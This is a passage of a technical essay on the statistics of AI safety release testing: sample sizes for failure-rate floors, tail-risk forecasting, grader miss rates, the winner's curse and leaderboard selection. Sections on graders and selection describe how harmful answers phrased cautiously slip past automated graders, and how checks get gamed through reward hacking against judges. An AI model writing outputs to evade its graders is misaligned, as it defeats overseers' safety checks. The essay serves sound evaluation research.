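All four give an unsafe candidate at most a 5% chance of passing, and the longer ones are less likely to fail a good candidate. The company must choose one before it sees any results. If it starts with 299 cases and adds more whenever there is a failure, an unsafe candidate gets several chances to pass, and the 5% limit no longer holds without a correction.

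### What public test suites can support

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites. For five of them, the table shows the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 1% or 0.1% would complete the suite without a failure.

| Suite | Cases | Clean result at 1% | Clean result at 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
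| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 cases, enough for a 1% floor, but none has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% floor. This comparison is based only on size, and two of the suites don't directly test whether a model gives unsafe responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions.

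The bounds also apply to each suite as a whole. If AdvBench's 520 prompts fell evenly into ten hazard categories, a clean result would still leave an upper bound of 5.6% on the rate in each category.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean cases, the odds favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives odds of only 1.3 to 1. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean cases before approving release in the first situation and 9,204 in the second.

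Relative floors can take even more testing because both systems' results are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### The same prompt, tried many times

Anthropic's testers sampled five answers to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but the four failures are a count of prompts. As Kaur points out, nobody can work out from this how many answers were harmful, which matters because answers are what users receive. In one of the four cases, the model went wrong in about half of its answers.

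Language models usually generate text partly at random, so each prompt x has its own probability of failure, p(x). The risk R is the average of p(x) over all prompts in the group. Trying each of n freshly drawn prompts once is still a valid test of R, because every try draws both a prompt and an answer at random. But this test reveals little about how the failures are spread over the prompts.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench on two small open-weight models, trying each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in another. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose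 from 84 to 290. Five tries were therefore enough to test a floor on the average rate, but they exposed only about half as many failing prompts for Qwen as 150 tries did, which matters if a user can retry until the model complies.

The number keeps growing with more tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT to five models. They first took one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then took 10,000 with the usual randomness.

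| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the automated grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions that produced only harmless answers would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 tries. The last column is therefore less certain than you would expect from the number of samples.

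The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A change that large isn't typical, but it shows that repeating one wording many times is no substitute for testing varied prompts.

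The failure rate also depends on the model's settings and on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports tests of four models on about 90 prompts, each run up to 100 times. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's were harmful. When failures to refuse were also counted, the rates rose to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish answers as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Under this broadest definition, the GPT-OSS rate fell to about 3% at temperature 0.8. A floor therefore needs a written definition of failure, and the company should test the candidate with the settings it will use after release.

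### Forecasting the worst prompt

For very rare failures, direct testing becomes impractical. A clean test for a floor of one failure in a million takes about three million cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use the fact that p(x) contains information even when every answer in the test is harmless. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of failure is closer to trouble than one with a 0.0001% chance, though both will probably pass a single try. Their method forecasts the highest p(x) among the n prompts that a model will receive after release:

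1. Draw m test prompts, between 100 and 1,000, and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. Treat the highest as the level that a share 1/(m + 1) of all prompts would reach, the second-highest as the level for a share 2/(m + 1), and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
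6. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which implies that the tails of many distributions approach this shape. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000, or a 0.2% chance of failure, and then 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, or 1.7%.

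Jones and colleagues tested the method on AI-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts and then checked the actual value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

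These results are good enough to warn a developer of trouble, but they don't establish a floor. The method gives a single estimate with no stated error probability, and that estimate concerns the worst prompt, whereas a floor limits the average over a group. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. According to the paper, the line can be wrong because the ten highest scores are noisy or because the true tail is curved. The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt, because a line fitted to the other prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to that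 kind. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself so that its tail follows the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

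Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, that of using one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely it was under the original model. This method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Their forecasts from 30% of the paraphrased questions closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. They also split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both sets.

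*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids extrapolation by estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. At each stage, the researchers keep the most extreme share of prompts and search near those for more extreme ones. They then multiply the shares, so three stages of 10% each reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

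### Near-duplicate prompts

The 299 cases have to be independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model handles one of them safely, it will probably handle the others too, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. A common correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (c − 1)ρ,

where c is the average number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 299 cases are then worth about 157, and a clean result bounds the failure rate at roughly 1.9% instead of 1%. If prompts from the same template always passed or failed together, 300 prompts from 30 templates would be worth 30 cases, with a bound of 9.5%. Kaur notes that the divisor is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters where the correlation is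 substantial.

Repeated tries of one prompt also form a cluster, as do an expert's attempts when the expert adapts each attack to the previous answer. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial, because a second independent trial would require starting again with a different expert, or with one who has no memory of the first.

Testers can avoid this problem by defining the population of prompts explicitly and drawing from it at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. A tester writes a program that generates independent prompts, so Clopper–Pearson intervals apply to the results. The guarantee covers only the prompts the program can generate, at the frequencies it gives them.

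### Graders that miss failures

Companies usually have another language model grade the answers, since people can't read them all. Suppose that this grader misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% will then appear to fail 0.8% of the time. Its chance of a clean result in 299 cases is 0.992^299, or 9.1%, instead of 5%. To restore the 5%, the company has to replace δ with 0.8δ in the formula:

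n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008) = 373.

If the grader misses half of the failures, the number of tests required rises to 598. If the grader misses every failure of a certain kind, no amount of testing with it will reveal those failures.

The miss rate is an estimate. If people identify 100 harmful answers and the grader misses 20 of them, the true miss rate could be as high as about 28%, and the test would then need 415 cases. The bound on the miss rate also has a 5% chance of being too low, so the overall chance of error could reach 10% unless the company makes both calculations stricter.

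False alarms have the opposite effect. If s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of all answers flagged is q = sR + f(1 − R), and therefore

R = (q − f) / (s − f).

Candidate Y has a true rate of 0.5%, but a grader with s = 80% and f = 1% would flag 1.4% of its answers, so Y would appear to break the floor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) both estimate the grader's error rates from cases that people have labelled, and the second uses them to adjust the pass mark. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in those estimates. An error of half a percentage point in f would move the estimate of R by about 0.6 points, more than half of the company's limit. Having people check every flagged answer is safer because it removes the false alarms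 and leaves only the misses to correct for.

A miss rate of 20% is realistic. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one of the researchers graded 200 answers by hand and found that the automated grader had caught 76% of the failures. However, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates can depend on the behaviour being graded, so they cannot in general be transferred from one AI agent to another. Measuring the miss rate on a new candidate is difficult when failures are rare, because a candidate that fails 1% of the time produces only about 100 failures in 10,000 answers. Developers are therefore tempted to measure it on failures from older or less safe models, which may be easier to spot.

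### Prompts that do not represent use

Even with a perfect grader and 299 independent prompts, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use if the failures are concentrated in requests that users often make but the test almost never includes. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, a failure rate on AdvBench is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

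*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes the openings of past conversations, removes identifying details, has the candidate model write the next response, and checks the results for misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its predictions before looking at data from real use. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. That is encouraging, but a floor depends on the rate itself, which is harder to predict than whether it will rise or fall.

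The sample-size formula applies to this method too. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested one model without a failure, the upper bound would be about 2.3 failures per million. Few others can use the method because outside evaluators generally have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can start with public collections of chats, but these may not match the traffic of the product under test.

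## How choosing among candidates and tests makes results look safer

The sample sizes in the last section apply only if the company picked one candidate before testing. But it has 20 candidates and wants to release whichever does best, so it has to allow for luck in the winner's result.

### The winner's curse

Suppose that k candidates are equally good and that each one's score has a random error with standard deviation σ (sigma). Every score is right on average, but the highest is too high on average, because the company picked it for being high. To see by how much, write candidate j's score as

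S_j = μ + σ(√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) ε_j).

Here μ is the candidates' true quality, Z is luck that they all share, such as an easy batch of questions, and ε_j is luck that affects only candidate j. Z and the ε_j are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ measures how much the candidates tend to err on the same items.

Shared luck raises all the scores equally, so it can't decide who wins. The winner is the candidate with the largest ε_j, and its score overstates its quality on average by

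σ √(1 − ρ) a_k,

where a_k is the expected value of the largest of k independent draws from that normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, and never exceeds √(2 ln k).

If the company measures usefulness with 500 questions and every candidate truly gets 80% right, σ is about 1.8 percentage points. The winning score is then too high by this many points:

| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
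|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 increases the overstatement by only about a third. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about two-thirds, and using four times as many questions would halve it.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ (tau) and their errors are independent, luck accounts for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate. When τ equals σ, half of the lead is real. The top scorer is still the company's best guess, but its score is a poor estimate of how it will do after release.

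### False passes in a pool of candidates

For failure rates the bias runs the other way, and the lowest observed rate is too low. Suppose that all 20 candidates have a true failure rate just above 1% in category D, and each takes the test of 299 prompts that allows no failures. Each has a 5% chance of a false pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

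The company would then hold a clean test result for a candidate that breaks the floor.

Independence is realistic if every candidate gets its own prompts. When candidates share a set of prompts, similar ones tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose that every candidate fails on the same 0.5% of prompts, and each also fails on a further 0.5% specific to it. The chance of at least one false pass then drops to 22%. If 90% of each candidate's failures are common to all, the chance is about 7%.

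The risk comes mainly from candidates close to the limit. Twenty independent candidates, each with a true rate of 2%, would produce at least one false pass only about 5% of the time, and candidate X, at 8%, has almost no chance of passing. But a developer that has been training its candidates to meet the floor should expect a pool of candidates that narrowly miss it.

The company will usually release the most useful of the candidates that pass, which can make an unsafe release more likely. Training that makes an assistant more willing to help can also make it more willing to help with harmful requests, so the candidates that break the floor may be the most useful ones. Suppose ten candidates fail 0.5% of the time, the other ten fail just over 1% of the time, and the second group is more useful. If the company picked at random among those that passed, it would release an unsafe candidate about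 17% of the time. If it picked the most useful, it would release an unsafe candidate whenever at least one passed, which happens 40% of the time. Picking the least useful would reduce the rate to about 3%.

When usefulness and safety trade off, as they did in GPT-6.1 Astra, a high usefulness score is a reason to test a candidate's safety more thoroughly.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

The formula implies that a developer can raise its published score by testing more versions, without improving any of them. Singh and colleagues checked this on Chatbot Arena, where Meta had tried 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organizers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

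The margin of error on each score was about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, σ is about 11 points, and two identical models would typically score 12 points apart. Chance could therefore easily produce the gap of 17, which is why the experiment is convincing. With the same σ, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

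Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice and found that the best score rose with the number of variants. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

The researchers found the private variants in a sample of votes they collected between January and March 2025. Google had 10 variants in that period, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The count for Meta is a minimum, since another 16 of its variants appeared on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Private testing also gives developers more user prompts. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer can train on these prompts, so its later candidates may be better suited to this leaderboard than to ordinary use.

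### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Someone looking at a leaderboard doesn't know how many hidden variants there were or how similar they were, so they can't correct for the winner's curse. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival would no longer be statistically convincing.

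They start from the assumption most favourable to a lucky win, that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. They then split the random error in the developer's lead into a part G that all k variants share and a part that is separate for each. With scores scaled so that σ is 1, the chance that the best variant leads by more than m is

P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k],

where Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution and E averages over G. The k-th power is the chance that all the variants stay at or below m. For each value of ρ, Yang and Chen find the largest k at which this probability is still 5% or less. The result is a sensitivity curve, which might show, for example, that a lead holds up against 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve uses the lowest correlation in the family because one unusual variant gives the developer an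 extra chance of a lucky score, which an average over many near-copies would conceal.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the answers of 395 models to 28,659 questions. Of 394 claims that a model beats the next-ranked model from another developer, 391 lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, when 1.64 would be needed. The benchmark is too small to separate neighbours, but this doesn't show that the rankings are wrong. Models further apart in the ranking are easier to distinguish.

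Hidden selection mattered for the three remaining claims. The top-ranked model's lead of 2.61 standard errors held up against 13 to 17 hidden variants if the lowest correlation between any two of them was 0.42 or 0.56, both illustrative values. Meta tested 27 variants on the other leaderboard. The lead would survive that many only if every two variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Nobody outside the developer can check these correlations. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction. The method assumes that the developer fixed its variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer that uses the scores to build its next variant.

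### Estimating the overstatement

When all the candidates' results are public, the overstatement can be estimated from the data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Their snapshot has 173 entries, and the two tied leaders solved 79.2% of the tasks. The correction is part of a method named RULER:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each task together.
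2. Score every model on these tasks and find the new winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The first steps recreate the winner's curse on a small scale, using the full benchmark in place of the truth. Keeping each task's results together preserves the overlap between models. The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark because of near-ties. Two equally good models will score slightly differently on the 500 tasks, and resampling at full size would treat that accidental gap as real. In smaller samples, the noise is much larger than the gap.

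For SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%. If the 13 models that Xu and colleagues place in the leading tier were equally good and made independent errors, the formula would give a correction of about 3 points. The actual correction is smaller because their errors overlap and some models are better than others. It still exceeds the median increase in the top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points. Seven of that year's 13 increases were smaller than the correction.

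Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest for a test with only 50 tasks. To check the method, the researchers repeatedly chose a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The average error in the winning score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. In simulations where the true scores were known, the average bias fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error in an individual winning score only fell from 1.97 to 1.55. The correction is therefore good at removing bias across many leaderboards but much less good at estimating how lucky a particular winner was. Its size is also imprecise. For SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 0.90 points, but a robustness check gave 1.12 to 1.20.

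RULER is poorly suited to setting a safety floor. A candidate with no failures in the full test has no failures in any resample, so resampling cannot show how much of that result was luck. The method also gives a best estimate, but a safety floor requires an upper bound on the failure rate.

### Candidates that fail together

The factor √(1 − ρ) makes the winner's curse small when candidates make nearly the same mistakes. Yang and Chen found pairs of models with a correlation as high as 0.985, which removes 88% of the winner's curse. They also trained ten variants of one model with preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. This training changed the model so little that the median correlation between variants was 0.81, which removes more than half of the winner's curse.

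Overlap among models helps explain why old benchmarks have lasted, even though years of reuse should have led researchers to pick models that were good only on those test questions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models for the image benchmark ImageNet agree with each other far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits the damage from reuse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that language models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Candidates from one company are therefore likely to make many of the same errors.

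However, ρ is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small model and scored them on two benchmarks with equal weight. With all the questions pooled, the correlation was about 0.90. But one benchmark had only 1,319 questions and the other had 14,042, so 91% of the random error in the combined score came from the smaller one, where the versions agreed much less. The correlation between the combined scores was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated the larger benchmark's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample. The winner's curse would be about 2.6 times as large with a correlation of 0.46 as with 0.92.

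Overlap also has a drawback for a safety floor. If 20 candidates fail on exactly the same prompts, the chance of a false pass stays at 5%, but when it happens, all 20 pass. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence of safety, even though it reflects only one lucky result.

### Checkpoints and prompts chosen on small tests

Developers most often select among checkpoints, because each training run produces many. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. They split the test questions in half and chose each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the run's last checkpoint on that half, but 0.05 points more accurate on the other half, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

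In the 60 mathematics runs with complete records, choosing the checkpoint with about 310 validation examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the last checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss, a common measure of how well a model predicts the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. A developer who searches for the best checkpoint on a small test may therefore get an inflated score and almost no improvement in the model.

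The drop can be much larger when the test is tiny. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes using about 36 questions per dataset to choose among checkpoints of a search agent. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia set and later 55.6% on 500 questions. With 36 questions, σ is about 8 points at that accuracy, so a fall of 11 points is roughly what the formula predicts for the best of eight equally good, independent checkpoints. Nearby checkpoints also changed rank. These are one practitioner's runs, and selection may not explain the whole drop, because two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave the same model averages of 30.8% and 23.1%.

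Choosing on a small test doesn't always do harm. *TrialJev* (2026), which presents a system for matching patients to clinical trials, used 15 patients to pick checkpoints. In two runs, a later checkpoint had almost the same test accuracy as the chosen one (75.48% against 75.18%, and 78.11% against 78.25%). The result for a smaller model, however, did depend on the selection rule. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used the same 100 prompts to choose checkpoints and to report results. Its researchers then split the prompts 200 times, choosing checkpoints on one part and scoring them on the other, and found no inflation in any of seven settings. This check is easy to run and shows whether selection has inflated the results in a particular case.

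Searching for a good prompt has the same effect as searching for a good checkpoint. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tuners to search for prompts that would help 11 open-weight models answer mathematics and law questions. They then scored the surviving prompts on a separate pool of questions and took the highest score, which was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the reference value is for a rule that spreads its choice over several good prompts instead of always using the top one.

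The error was large enough to change decisions. In one set of comparisons on law questions, using the highest score to judge whether tuning had helped or hurt gave the right answer in only 15 of 44 cases.

### Publishing only the favourable tests

Selecting among tests works much like selecting among candidates. If a model fails just over 1% of the time and its developer repeats the 299-prompt test with new prompts until a run has no failures, the developer has a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts. Readers who see only the last attempt will think the error probability is 5%.

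Leaving out bad results also inflates an average. Suppose a developer runs ten equally difficult benchmarks, each with a random error of 1.8 points, and publishes the average of the best seven. Luck alone will inflate that average modestly, by about 0.8 points.

Leaving out test results may do real harm when a system has to meet a safety floor, because the missing tests can be the ones that measure a real weakness. If the company published candidate X's results for categories A, B and C but left out D, every published number could be accurate and X would appear to meet the floor even if it fell short on D. A statistical correction for luck would not fix this. Readers need a list of the tests that the company planned and ran.

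Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Permanent publication would let readers correct for the number of attempts. A limit alone would reduce the winner's curse but not remove it, because with independent errors the best of three scores is still too high by 0.85σ on average.

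### Scoring only the answered cases

A system can also do the selecting, by declining some cases. Researchers call this selective classification. The system has a confidence score c(x) for each case x and answers only when c(x) reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the failure rate among those. The two are related by

failures per case = coverage × selective risk.

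Selective risk is the failure rate among the requests a system answers. A system that answers every request and one that answers only a fifth of them can both have a selective risk of 1%, although the second produces a fifth as many failures. The second system's selective risk also doesn't measure how often it would fail on the four-fifths it declines, which matters if a later version answers more requests.

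Declining uncertain cases usually lowers the average error among the rest, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that the group with the lowest accuracy can gain less than others or even lose accuracy. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets where models were known to rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photo. As the classifiers declined more cases, average accuracy improved on all five. Accuracy in the worst group fell on a dataset of celebrity photos, moved both up and down on three others, and improved slowly on a dataset of sentence pairs. When the classifier answered only half of the sentence pairs, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

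Confident mistakes cause this. A classifier that relies on the background will label a waterbird over land as a landbird with high confidence. If it declines the cases where its confidence is lowest, it may drop correct answers in that group and keep the wrong ones. Candidate X gives 80 harmful answers per 1,000 requests in category D. If it declined the 500 requests where its confidence was lowest, and all 80 harmful answers were among the other 500, the rate among answered requests would double from 8% to 16%.

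When Jones, Sagawa and colleagues first trained the classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group, letting them decline cases helped all the groups. That training required group labels.

Later work on language models has found the same weakness. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one confidence threshold for all questions to keep errors within a fixed limit. When the mix of question types changed moderately, the system exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for each group, two of three models never exceeded it in 500 trials on a set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On another benchmark, some models declined every question under the same method.

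*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the opposite problem arises when a scoring rule treats a wrong answer and no answer alike, because a model then loses nothing by guessing. Training a model to decline may also achieve less than the scores suggest. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent benefit to better answers, and little to better decisions about when to decline.

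A failure rate for answered cases means little unless the developer also reports, for each group, how many cases the system declined.

### What fresh test data can fix

If the company chooses a candidate and then tests it on new prompts from the same population, the winner's curse disappears, because the candidate's earlier luck doesn't affect the new results. In the pool of 20 independent candidates just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes falsely and the one chosen then completes 299 new prompts without a failure is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. If that candidate fails and the company tries another on the same prompts, selection begins again. Release tests need further corrections to account for this and for selection repeated over many updates.

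Fresh prompts don't correct a biased grader. Suppose two candidates both give harmful answers 2% of the time. One writes them bluntly, and the automated grader misses 20% of them. The other wraps them in cautious language, and the grader misses 80%. The blunt candidate has a 0.8% chance of a clean result on 299 prompts, and the cautious one a 30% chance. Selection will favour the candidate whose harmful answers the grader is more likely to miss, and that candidate will have the same advantage on the next 299 prompts.

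Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrate a similar failure outside AI safety. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities and designed the simulation so that no placement rule could raise employment above what random placement achieved. A standard method chose a rule using a predictive model, then used a model to estimate how well the rule would work, and reported employment gains of around 60%. They show that training the second model on separate data does not solve the problem, because both models can have the same bias, so the second model can repeat the errors that made the rule look good to begin with.

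Adding more graders may not help much either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that AI judges from different providers can still make the same mistakes, and that a judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark does not carry over to answers a model has learned to write for that judge. To find harm the grader misses, people have to read a random sample of the answers it passed, including some from the candidate the company intends to release.

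## Release tests that stay valid after selection

A release test is a pass-or-fail check of whether a candidate meets the safety floors. The company can deploy only a candidate that passes. With 20 candidates, the company can choose first and test only its choice, test every candidate to a stricter standard, or put the candidates in order and test them one at a time.

### Choosing first, then testing

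Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, call an algorithm "Seldonian" if it limits the probability of returning a solution that misbehaves. The user defines misbehaviour with a function g, which is above zero when a solution is unacceptable. For the company's floor in category D, g(m) would be R_D(m) − 1%. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

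1. Split the data into two parts, D1 and D2.
2. Use D1 to pick the one candidate that should perform best while also being likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use D2 to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns from the data D, the guarantee is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

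The developer can search as aggressively as it likes on D1, because the search doesn't use D2. In the running example, the company would choose one of its 20 candidates using one set of prompts, and that candidate would then need 299 clean results per category on a separate set.

The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as acceptable behaviour. That makes sense for a relative floor, because the company keeps its current version and nothing gets worse. For an absolute floor, it makes sense only if the current version also meets the floor, or if the company would rather offer no assistant than one below the floor.

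The test also needs a valid bound. Hoeffding's inequality works for any measure with a known range, while Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation "quasi-Seldonian". The difference matters when failures are rare, because the t-test's upper bound is the observed average plus a multiple of the observed standard deviation. If a test finds no failures, both are zero, so the bound is zero whether the test used ten prompts or 10,000. The company should use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

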